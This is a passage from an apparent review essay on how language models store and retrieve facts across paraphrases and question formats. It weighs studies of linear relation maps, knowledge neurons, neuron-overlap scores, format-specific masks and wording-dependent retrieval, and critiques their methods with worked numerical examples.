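The matrix W contains the derivatives of F with respect to s, so it records how small changes in the subject's state change the final state. The researchers calculated W and b for eight example subjects and averaged them to get a single map for each relation r. Because these maps underestimated the size of the changes, they also multiplied the matrix by a constant β:

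map(s) = βW_r s + b_r

They then applied the map to new subjects. A working map for "plays the instrument" would take the state for Miles Davis to a vector that the model decodes as "trumpet" and the state for Cat Stevens to one that it decodes as "guitar". They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and for 48% of the relations the map gave the model's own answer for a majority of subjects. The method worked much less well on the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added anything. This fits the first step of the recall pathway.

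The maps also worked in reverse. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", the researchers used the inverse of W_r to calculate how the state for Miles Davis had to change, then made that change inside the model. Such edits could control the output, which is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information in s. But the method failed for some relations that the model answers well, such as the CEO of a company. The researchers conclude that models recall superficially similar facts in quite different ways. The researchers tested only facts the model already answered correctly, and they checked only the first token of each answer.

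More recent work supports the idea that the subject's state contains many attributes in an easily readable form. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on the state at the subject's last token and tested them on subjects they had not been trained on. The probes ranked every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, and a score of 1 would mean the right one always came first. In the best layers, the scores averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

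When the subject comes first, the wording of the relation can affect the answer in Hernandez and colleagues' formula only through the matrix W_r and the constant b_r. If "was born in" and "is native to" produce nearly the same matrix and constant, they will usually produce the same answer for every subject. One could test this by estimating a map from one wording and checking how well it predicts the model's answers to the other. To show that the map is specific to birthplaces, one would also have to check that it fails on other relations.

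This second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps gave the right answer for more than 70% of another relation's subjects. For example, the relations "country of capital city" and "country of food" both depend on a general "country of X" property. The maps seem to extract broad properties like this one rather than individual relations.

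That could make recall robust to rewording, because two paraphrases would only need to be about the same broad property. But a person may have been born in one country and be a citizen of another, and a map that extracted only "the country" would not distinguish the two, so something else in the model would have to. The accuracy of linear maps can also seem more impressive without a baseline. On a larger set of 79 relations, Christ and colleagues' compressed maps were right for 42% of new subjects, while always guessing the most common answer was right for 30%.

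### An answer as a sum of many contributions

The constant b_r is the same for every subject, so it can favour some answers before the model takes the subject into account. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found parts of a model that do much the same. They studied Pythia-2.8b with a small set of handwritten prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The model's final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all its heads and feed-forward blocks. Converting this state into token scores, or logits, is almost linear, so they could calculate how much each part added to the logit of each possible answer.

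Four kinds of contribution combined to produce the answer:

- Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and raise the logits of its attributes.
- Relation heads attend mainly to the relation words and raise many answers of the right type, such as the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- Feed-forward blocks at the final position also raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

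The subject heads do this even when the question is about something else. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". In prompts about capitals, the relation heads raised the logits of roughly the same cities for every country. Neither kind of head needs to identify the right answer by itself. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to recognizing multiples of 6 by adding one point if a number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3. Only multiples of 6 earn both points and pass a threshold of 1.5.

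These results are some of the best evidence for one stored fact behind every wording. If a subject head contributes "basketball" even when the question is about countries, it should also contribute it to any paraphrase of a question about sports. The size of the contribution may still vary, because the relation words can affect how strongly the head attends to the subject.

A sum can also explain how the answer changes when most of the process stays the same. The numbers below are invented for two prompts, "Australia has its capital in" (A) and "Australia's capital is the city of" (B). In this example, only the relation heads respond differently to the two prompts.

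| Contribution (invented logits) | Canberra, A | Sydney, A | Canberra, B | Sydney, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

In A, the relation heads favour capitals. In B, the words "the city of" make them favour large cities in general, and Sydney overtakes Canberra. Counting only these two answers, the probability of Canberra falls from 67% to 48%. The model retrieves the same information about Australia in both cases, but that information favours Canberra by only 0.1, so a small change elsewhere is enough to change the answer.

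If this explanation is right, rewording should change answers mostly for facts where the leading candidates were already close. If the shared contributions favoured Canberra by 3 points, the same change of wording would make no difference. Frequent switches when one answer had a large lead would be harder to reconcile with a shared core.

Chughtai and colleagues studied how the parts of a model combine, and only suggest that this could help explain when a model handles paraphrases. They used only prompts for which the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and examined other models briefly. In larger models, the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject, so the heads' roles may be less distinct. Adding up contributions is also compatible with the second view of recall, since different heads could supply them for different wordings.

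### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues looked for shared storage more directly, by trying to find the individual neurons that express a fact. They studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, and examined the neurons at the blank that the model had to fill in. For each neuron they calculated an attribution score with a method called integrated gradients. Let w be the neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and P(x) the probability of the correct answer when that activation is set to x. The score is:

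Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

The researchers raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured at each step how sensitive the answer's probability was to that activation, and added up the results. Measuring sensitivity only at the normal value could miss an important neuron whose effect had already levelled off.

A single prompt also activates neurons that respond to its grammar or vocabulary, so the researchers compared the prompts for each fact. They used 27,738 facts and 34 relations from ParaRel, with an average of 8.63 sentence patterns per relation. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those that recurred in enough of the prompts for the same fact. The required share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained.

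Each fact had 4.13 neurons on average. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them increased it by 31.17%. (These are relative changes, so a 29.03% reduction would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35.) For neurons chosen only for being highly active, zeroing the activations reduced the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them reduced it by 1.27%.

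However, the method partly assumes what these results seem to show. It keeps only neurons that different wordings share, and relaxes this requirement when too few remain, so it would find a few shared neurons for each fact under many conditions. Imagine two models in which every prompt activates 20 high-scoring neurons, 4 of which recur across all wordings. In the first model, the other 16 respond to grammar, while in the second they hold a separate copy of the fact for each wording. The method would discard the 16 and return the same 4 in both cases. Dai and colleagues treat the discarded neurons as false positives, but this is a hypothesis rather than a finding.

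The effect of setting the neurons to zero is also partly expected from how the score is defined. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is switched off, so a high score means a large drop. The experiment does show that the effect survives when several neurons are off together, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

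Another test depends less on how the neurons were chosen. The researchers collected sentences from the web that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, and hid the object. The fact's neurons activated at 0.485 on average on these sentences, and at 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject but not necessarily the object. This is better evidence that the neurons respond to a fact in new wordings. But in the second group the researchers hid random words, so the model was often predicting a different kind of word. A neuron that responded whenever the missing word was likely to be a city would also have produced some of this difference.

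They also tried to replace facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. This made the new answer the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. The neurons clearly matter, but changing them was usually not enough to replace the fact.

Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found were in BERT's last few layers, whereas Geva and colleagues found that early layers supply the information about the subject. The two results may describe different stages of recall, because Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank and could not have found any that act at the subject's name. BERT may also work differently from GPT models.

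### Whether attribution finds storage or influence

An attribution score measures how much a neuron influences the answer, but a high score doesn't show that the neuron stores the fact. A neuron that made "Dublin" more likely in any sentence about Ireland would get a high score for every wording of the question about Ireland's capital, even though it didn't represent the fact that Dublin is the capital.

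In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. BERT had to choose the word that agreed with the noun in pairs such as "this student" and "these students". The method identified one neuron in most singular cases (93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that") and another in all the plural ones. These neurons were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and the method narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts.

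Switching off the plural neuron made words like "several" and "both" less likely before a plural noun. It also affected "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward neurons hold "token expression patterns" like this, not knowledge.

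They also point out that changing these neurons seldom changes the final answer. In their tests, it reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices about grammar. They cite other researchers' results, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer for 1.66% to 47.86% of facts, depending on the model and dataset.

These results are a good reason not to treat a knowledge neuron as the place where a fact is stored, but they are weaker evidence against a shared core. The token expression patterns behind a fact could still be the same for every wording, in which case the first view could be right. The low success rates may only mean that a fact depends on many more neurons than the method selects, which would fit the additive account. Finding grammar and facts with the same method also doesn't show that they work in the same way, because a method that detects influence will detect it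 in both.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, raises a more serious doubt about what the method finds. He applied it to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, using 20 prompts about different facts. Many of the same neurons came up whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter", and eight were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons that stored individual facts should have differed from one fact to another.

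Balogh then set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero, and the probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. He thinks these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them reduces competition for the answer that attention has already brought to the final position. He compares the neurons to highway signs because they affect the model's answer without containing it.

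The result is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' definition, under which a positive score means that switching off a neuron lowers the probability of the answer. Zeroing 20 such neurons together could raise that probability only if they interacted strongly. Alternatively, the experiment may have ranked neurons by the size of their effect in either direction. It would then have included some that lower the answer's probability, which Dai and colleagues' threshold would exclude, and the result would be little evidence about the neurons they identified.

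There are other reasons not to extend the finding to BERT. Balogh examined one layer of one small model, and he leaves open whether neurons in BERT store facts. The neurons Dai and colleagues identified in BERT also differed much more from fact to fact than the ones Balogh examined, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

Balogh's results don't contradict the recall pathway, in which attention extracts the answer from information at the subject's name. They may also suggest one way rewording affects the output. A model is more likely to put "the" or "a" after "The capital of France is" than after "The capital of France is the city of". If neurons in the last layer respond to this difference, they could change the model's next word even when it has retrieved "Paris" for both wordings. Testing this would require paraphrases of the same fact, but Balogh's 20 prompts were about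 different facts.

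## The case for storage that depends on how the question is put

On the second view, a model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France separately for different ways of asking about it. Training doesn't rule this out, because a model that learned the fact separately from encyclopedia sentences and from quiz questions could predict the next word in both as well as a model that learned it once.

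One group of researchers tested this view by comparing paraphrases and found that they share few neurons. Another group compared formats and found parameters that seem to be used for one fact in only one format.

### How many neurons paraphrases share

If a few neurons hold a fact, an attribution method should find the same neurons whichever paraphrase the model receives. Dai and colleagues could not test this properly, because they discarded neurons that didn't recur across wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, kept all the high-scoring neurons for each wording and measured how much the sets overlap:

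CS = (neurons in at least two of the sets) / (neurons in any of the sets)

Suppose three wordings give the sets of neurons {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. Two of the nine different neurons, a and b, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. A stricter score that counted only neurons in all three sets would be 1/9. The researchers chose the lenient version so that occasional attribution errors would matter less.

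They applied it to 27,610 facts from ParaRel in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used Dai and colleagues' attribution method and two variants that start from a prompt with one word blanked out instead of from zero activation. A fact counted as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3.

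However, even the "consistent" facts weren't very consistent. In Llama 3, their average score was between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the method, so more than four-fifths of the neurons for such facts typically appeared for only one wording. When an algorithm chose the cutoff from the data (about 0.08), the average was between 0.14 and 0.16.

The share of inconsistent facts also depends on the cutoff. In Llama 2, raising it from 0.1 to about 0.17 increased the share from 55% to 70%. Chen and colleagues report an extremely significant difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they used those same scores to divide the facts into the two groups, so the test would find a difference even if the scores formed one continuous range.

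A low score is also compatible with a shared core. In the two models imagined earlier, every wording activates 20 high-scoring neurons, 4 of which recur across all wordings. With eight wordings, the score is 4/(4 + 8 × 16), or 0.03, which is the average for inconsistent facts in Llama 3. The score is the same whether the other 16 neurons respond to grammar or hold a separate copy of the fact. A stricter attribution threshold that kept the 4 shared neurons but only 4 others per wording would raise the score to 4/36, or 0.11, and the fact would be classified as consistent.

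The overlap results are therefore good evidence that attribution doesn't return a fixed set of neurons for a fact, but much weaker evidence that each set stores the fact. It would help to know how much the sets overlap for different facts asked in the same sentence pattern, since a score of 0.16 would mean more if that baseline were close to zero.

### Erasing a fact through one wording

Editing experiments can show whether the neurons matter. Chen and colleagues set to zero the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer to that wording and to its paraphrases. They also measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

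| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording fails | Paraphrases fail | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those that score well across wordings | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

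Erasing the neurons affected paraphrases as often as the original wording for consistent facts, but almost never affected paraphrases for inconsistent ones. GPT-2 showed a similar contrast. The original wording failed about half the time for both kinds of fact, while paraphrases failed for 47% of consistent facts and 9% of inconsistent ones. This is the study's best evidence for storage that depends on wording, because it shows what the model can still do without the neurons.

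But Llama 3 still answered the original wording correctly in about two-thirds of cases. The selected neurons were usually not needed even for the wording used to select them, so they can't be the only place where the model stores the fact.

The results for consistent facts also show that neuron overlap is a poor measure of how much two wordings share. Fewer than a fifth of the neurons recurred across wordings, yet erasing the neurons for one wording harmed recall under the others just as much. Recall of these facts probably depended mostly on the few shared neurons.

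The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with separate storage. To choose better neurons for editing, Chen and colleagues computed each neuron's average attribution score over the paraphrases and subtracted a penalty for variation:

0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

A neuron with a score of 1 for one of eight wordings and 0 for the rest would get 0.7 × 0.125 − 0.3 × 0.33, or about −0.01, so the method would reject it. Erasing the neurons it selected made 30% of paraphrases fail instead of 4%, with little damage to the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues say this supports their view that neurons are tied to particular queries. The result seems easier to explain if even inconsistent facts have some neurons that matter for many wordings. But the method sets its cutoff relative to the best-scoring neuron, so for some facts it may have combined neurons that each serve only two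 or three wordings.

Several of the same researchers have treated disagreement between paraphrases as measurement error. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar score to look for neurons common to paraphrases in seven languages. In Llama 3, erasing those neurons succeeded for 68% of the targeted facts on average, compared with 41% for the same number of random neurons. But only 10% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence of where the model stores any particular fact.

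### Whether attention selects the neurons

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, "query localization", in which each wording has its own knowledge neurons, at least for inconsistent facts. In their account, the attention heads determine which of these neurons become active, so that the model can use the right ones for the prompt.

To test the first part, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for one wording had a much larger effect than all the neurons found for its paraphrases combined. Some of this difference is expected, because attribution selects neurons for their effect on that exact prompt. The result is still informative, because the combined set will usually be larger. The neurons common to all the other paraphrases had the least effect, but this is weaker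 evidence, since inconsistent facts have few such neurons by definition.

For the second part, the researchers weakened attention to positions in the prompt that received more than 30% of the average attention. This lowered the activations of the knowledge neurons found for that wording, as well as the probability of the right answer. The activations of random neurons and of neurons found for other paraphrases hardly changed.

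The first view makes much the same prediction. On Geva and colleagues' account, attention brings the relation and the subject's attributes to the final position, so neurons that respond to this information should become less active when less of it arrives. A more discriminating test would be to copy the output of the attention heads from one paraphrase into another. If attention selects between separate stores, the neurons used for the first paraphrase should become active in the second, and those normally used for the second should become inactive.

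### When a fact appears in different formats during training

A database would use the same record to complete "The capital of France is" and to judge whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models do the same, first by following them through training and then by looking for the parameters used for each format.

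The training experiment used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints, or copies of the model saved throughout its training. The researchers tested 105 of these checkpoints on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They asked for each fact using ten paraphrases in each of six formats: sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, and judging a statement true or false.

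If all formats use one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it has mastered. Let E(f, t) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t, and E(t) the first at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all facts in that format. Then a single store predicts:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other format), E(t))

For example, suppose the model masters the open-question format at checkpoint 10 and first retrieves the capital of Chad at checkpoint 20, when given a fill-in-the-blank prompt. It should then also answer an open question about Chad's capital by checkpoint 20. If it can do so only at checkpoint 35, or never, the prediction fails.

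The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, it failed for 50.3%. A fact counted as reliably retrieved if the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over the paraphrases. Changing this threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference to the smaller model's failure rate, but at 0.8 the larger model's rate fell to 33.5%.

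This test is very strict. Once the model retrieves a quarter of the facts in one format, it must retrieve in that format every fact it knows in any other. A fact that appears one checkpoint late counts as a failure, just like one that never appears.

The failures also depended on which kind of format came first. When the model had first retrieved a fact in a format that requires it to produce the answer, the fact appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. When it had first retrieved the fact by choosing or judging an answer, the range was 3% to 42%. (Both ranges leave out true/false questions as the second format, which the model mastered very late.) A single store could produce this asymmetry if facts in it vary in strength. A weak memory of N'Djamena might be enough to pick it out of four cities but not to name it. Elhelo and colleagues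 likewise suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge. Failures between two formats that both require producing the answer are better evidence against a single store.

### The interaction between fact and format

The researchers also analysed how the probability of the right answer depends on the fact and the format. For fact f, format t and paraphrase p, they modelled the logarithm of that probability as a sum:

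y = μ + α_f + β_t + γ_ft + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_f is how well the model knows the fact, β_t is how easy the format is, and ε is the variation between paraphrases. The interaction γ_ft is anything specific to that fact in that format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that with a single store γ_ft should be zero, because a fact that is easier than another in one format should be easier by the same amount in every format.

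The interaction between fact and format was nonzero at every checkpoint and grew during training. In the final model it accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact and 3% for the format. The largest share, 39%, came from differences between paraphrases within a format, although some of that may come from paraphrases that are harder for every fact.

An interaction on this scale doesn't require separate stores. Suppose each fact has one stored strength, which determines the log-odds of the right answer in both formats. For open questions, the log-odds are 4 for France's capital and 0 for Chad's, and multiple choice adds 3 to both. The probabilities are then 98% and 50% for open questions, and 99.9% and 95% for multiple choice. The gap in log-probability between the two facts shrinks from 0.67 to 0.05 because probabilities can't exceed 1. The analysis would show an interaction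 even though both formats use the same stored strengths. The 23% could therefore come partly from separate storage and partly from the choice of scale.

### Searching for parameters that serve one fact in one format

The second experiment looked inside OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion. Elhelo and colleagues dropped sentence completion and added questions that need two steps, such as asking for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. For each fact and format, they trained a mask, which selects some of the model's feed-forward neurons and attention heads. Training adjusted the selection to meet four conditions:

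- Necessity: switching off the selected parts should reduce the probability of the right answer to the level of guessing.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replaced the subject's name with letters such as "xx", then copied in the selected parts' activations from the intact prompt. This should restore the right answer.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
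- Sparsity: the mask should select as few parts as possible.

They found such masks for every model and dataset. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations into the damaged prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. In the largest model, which they tested on two datasets, the reductions were 10% to 93%, and accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%.

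Formats that require the model to produce an answer were easier to separate than those that require it to choose or judge one. The researchers scored each mask by how far it fell short of a clean separation, where 0 means it removed its target completely and affected nothing else. The average score was 0.11 for the first group and 0.21 for the second. True/false questions had the worst score, at 0.25, followed by questions that ask for the incorrect option, at 0.24.

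These results are hard to explain if a model stores each fact once and has one general mechanism for retrieving facts in each format. Switching off the stored fact should impair recall of that fact in every format, and switching off the mechanism should impair recall of every fact in that format, but the masks had neither effect.

However, the researchers trained the masks to do neither. A shared store S could supply the answer to neurons A for open questions and to neurons B for true/false questions, with A and B handling only this fact. The search would then return A and B as separate masks and leave out S, because switching S off would harm the other format and violate the specificity condition. Copying A's activations could still restore the answer, because they come from a run in which S was working. So separate masks show that some parameters serve one format, but they don't rule out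 a shared part.

Elhelo and colleagues reply that any readout mechanism used for only one fact in one format already encodes which fact it is used for, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction between storage and readout. That may be a fair description of A and B, but S would still exist and both formats would depend on it.

They also required the masks for each fact to be disjoint, so no neuron or head could belong to two of them. When they removed this requirement, the masks still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. The separation is therefore less of an artefact of that requirement, but the specificity condition still applied and would have kept most shared neurons out.

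The architecture gives another reason to expect a shared part. In the researchers' example prompts, the open question and the multiple-choice question are identical until the options appear, so they produce the same hidden states at "France". The same is true of paraphrases that begin with the same name. Switching off a neuron therefore changes those states in the same way in both prompts. If this makes only one of the answers worse, the difference must arise later, when the model uses the information it has gathered about France.

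### Why the masks count in favour of paraphrase invariance

Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five paraphrases and tested it on two others in the same format. The masks worked on the new paraphrases, so different wordings within a format must depend on many of the same parameters. For paraphrases, this supports the view that storage doesn't depend on how the question is put, even though the study as a whole argues that it does. The result also conflicts with the idea that each query has its own knowledge neurons.

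The same search might still find masks for single paraphrases. The researchers looked for parameters that work across the five paraphrases and are specific to a format. They could instead look for parameters that affect one paraphrase and leave the other four intact. If such masks were just as easy to find, the separation between formats would be better evidence of the search's flexibility than of how the model organizes facts. If the search failed, that would be strong evidence that formats divide a model's knowledge in a way that paraphrases don't. The researchers tested their masks on facts and paraphrases held back from training, but this only rules out masks that fit the training prompts by accident.

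The paper's limitations section narrows the result further. The experiments cover only facts expressed as triples, and the masks cover only facts that the model already answered well in every format, so the results don't show that separate storage causes a model to know an answer in one format and miss it in another. Elhelo and colleagues also say that a mask may not contain everything that encodes a fact, and that they did not determine how many different sets of parameters could do the same job.

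### Reasoning as a way to use other formats

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it can state a fact in a different format from the question. Asked whether Lyon is the capital of France, it might first write "The capital of France is Paris". Elhelo and colleagues suggest that this lets the model use parameters tied to other formats, which would help explain why reasoning recovers facts that a direct answer misses. If so, reasoning should protect the model when they switch off the mask for the question's format, but make it more vulnerable when they switch off another format's mask.

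For facts about landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off the mask for the question's own format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off whichever other format's mask did the most harm for each fact reduced direct accuracy by at most 8%, but reduced accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Other models and datasets showed similar patterns.

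The first effect fits the second view well, but it also fits a shared store with a separate readout for each format, because stating the fact in other words would bypass the damaged readout. The second effect may have a simpler cause. The model could write up to 200 tokens of reasoning, and a slip in any of them could lead it to the wrong answer, so almost any damage might harm reasoned answers more than direct ones. Choosing the most harmful mask for each fact would also exaggerate the losses in whichever condition varies more. A control that switched off the same number of random neurons and heads, again choosing the worst of several attempts, would show how much of the loss depends on the other format's parameters.

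### Several sets of neurons for one fact

A model may also store a fact in several places without using different places for different wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, describe "degenerate knowledge neurons", a term they borrow from biology, where different structures can perform the same function. In their example of a fact with ten knowledge neurons, switching off either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 has little effect, but switching off all five greatly reduces the probability of the right answer. They conclude that both sets store the fact and that the model needs at least one of them. They distinguish this from plain redundancy because each set may also help to store other facts, so the model could not lose either without harm.

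The earlier method searched only for pairs of single neurons, because testing every possible combination would take too long. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*. They grouped a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the groups that could produce the answer by themselves. In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's groups reduced the probability of the answer by 9.3% on average, and switching off all of them reduced it by 55.6%. With the earlier method's pairs, switching off both neurons reduced it by only 0.9%.

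This pattern doesn't prove that each group holds a complete copy. Suppose two groups each add 3 logits to the right answer's lead over its only rival, and nothing else separates the two answers. The right answer's probability is 99.8% with both groups on (a lead of 6), 95% with one off (a lead of 3), and 50% with both off. Turning off the first group lowers the probability slightly and turning off the second lowers it much more, as in GPT-2, even though the groups only contribute to a sum of the kind Chughtai and colleagues describe.

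Even complete copies of a fact would not amount to storage that depends on wording. If sets A and B are redundant, every wording can use either, so switching off A alone should leave all the answers intact. If A serves one wording and B another, switching off A should make only the first wording fail. Redundancy should make a model more robust to rewording, because a wording that fails to activate one set may still activate the other. In line with this, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* reports that switching off degenerate neurons made GPT-2 and Llama 2 worse at handling small errors in the prompt, such as missing characters.

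Elhelo and colleagues argue that their masks are not just redundant copies, because switching one off harms performance on its own format. In Llama 3, erasing the neurons for the original wording of inconsistent facts made the model fail on that wording in 34% of cases and on paraphrases in 4%, which looks like separate storage. But in the other 66%, the model still answered the original wording correctly, which could mean that it had another copy of the fact or that the erased neurons contributed too little to matter.

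The same arrangement can also look like separate stores or redundant ones, depending on how strong the rival answers are. Suppose set A contributes 3 points to the right answer and set B contributes 1 in the first wording, and the reverse in the second. If the right answer needs more than 2 points to beat its rivals, switching off A makes only the first wording fail, and switching off B only the second. If it needs just half a point, switching off either set makes neither wording fail. Both wordings use both sets in each case. To tell this arrangement from stores that really are separate or redundant, researchers would need to measure how much each set contributes under each wording, as well as whether the model still answers correctly.

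## The case for a stored fact that only some wordings can reach

On the third view, a model stores a fact once, but a prompt retrieves the fact only if it produces a suitable hidden state. A model may therefore have learned the capital of Chad and still answer wrongly because the prompt doesn't produce that state.

Suppose a single feed-forward neuron pushes the output towards "N'Djamena" whenever its match with the hidden state, k · h, exceeds 4. Any prompt about Chad's capital contributes 3 to the match. An ending in "is" adds 2, and an ending in a colon subtracts 2. "The capital of Chad is" then gives a match of 5 and retrieves the answer, while "Capital of Chad:" gives 1 and doesn't. Any change that raised the match by more than 3 would let the model answer the second prompt from the same stored fact, even if the change had nothing to do with Chad.

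### Learning a wording before learning the fact

When a model gives the right answer after "is" and the wrong one after a colon, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may be unable to retrieve it after a colon. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training a model in two stages. They mainly used Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, and made-up countries and capitals, so the model could not know or guess the answers beforehand.

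In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts in five wordings: a statement, a line such as "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. Another copy was trained on the same facts only as statements, with the same total amount of text. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, each written as "The capital of X is Y" and repeated about eleven times. Any difference in how the two copies retrieve the new facts must come from the first stage.

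The researchers tested 300 of the new facts with eight prompts. Apart from the training statement, neither stage had used any of the eight. The table gives the percentage of capitals that each copy generated exactly, averaged over eight training runs:

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of X is (training statement) | 99.5 | 99.7 |
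| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

When tested with the training statement, both copies appeared to have learned the new facts equally well, with no detectable difference even in the probability they gave to the right answer. But the last prompt, which looks like an item in a list, retrieved none of the facts from one copy and nearly all of them from the other.

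Weak learning probably does not explain the zero. Jang and colleagues quadrupled the length of the second stage for the statement-only copy, and the list prompt still retrieved nothing in any of the eight runs.

The success of the other copy is a problem for the view that each wording has its own store. That copy never saw X's capital in a list, so training can't have created a separate record for list prompts. The list prompt must use what the model learned from the statement. (The list prompt is not very new, however. It differs from a first-stage wording only by a dash, so the experiment shows transfer from old facts to new ones more clearly than transfer to new wordings.)

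The effect of the first stage hardly depended on the facts in it. When the researchers paired every country with another country's capital, the model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list prompt. When the first stage contained currencies and no capitals, it retrieved 90.0%. Including a few examples of the five wordings in the second stage also helped. With 5% of the new facts written in those wordings, the model retrieved 38.1% of the facts that had appeared only as statements from the list prompt, and with 20% it retrieved 74.4%. Using ordinary paraphrases of the statement for 5% of the facts instead raised the figure to only 0.3%.

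### The end of the prompt and the order of its words

Whether a prompt worked depended mostly on how it ended. In the statement-only copy, "- Capital of X is" retrieved 94.8% of the capitals, although it differs from the list prompt only in its last token. Thirty tokens of irrelevant text before the request didn't change which prompts worked. The researchers also chose sixteen prompts in advance and counted how many of the training statement's final tokens each prompt repeated just before the answer. Average accuracy was 2% for prompts that repeated one token, 42% for two, 59% for three and 97% for four.

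The prompt's ending mattered, but the prompt also had to name the relation with the word the model had learned. "The capital in X is" retrieved 89.1% of the facts, while "The chief city in X is" retrieved only 8.5%, although both end in "in X is".

Word order may matter as well. The three prompts that repeated just one token, including "X's capital is", all put the country before the word "capital", whereas every training sentence in both stages put it after. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at X in "X's capital is" contains nothing about capitals, but in training X always followed "capital of". If the model attached the new capital to the state at X after "capital of", the possessive prompt would fail to retrieve it, regardless of what happened at the end of the prompt.

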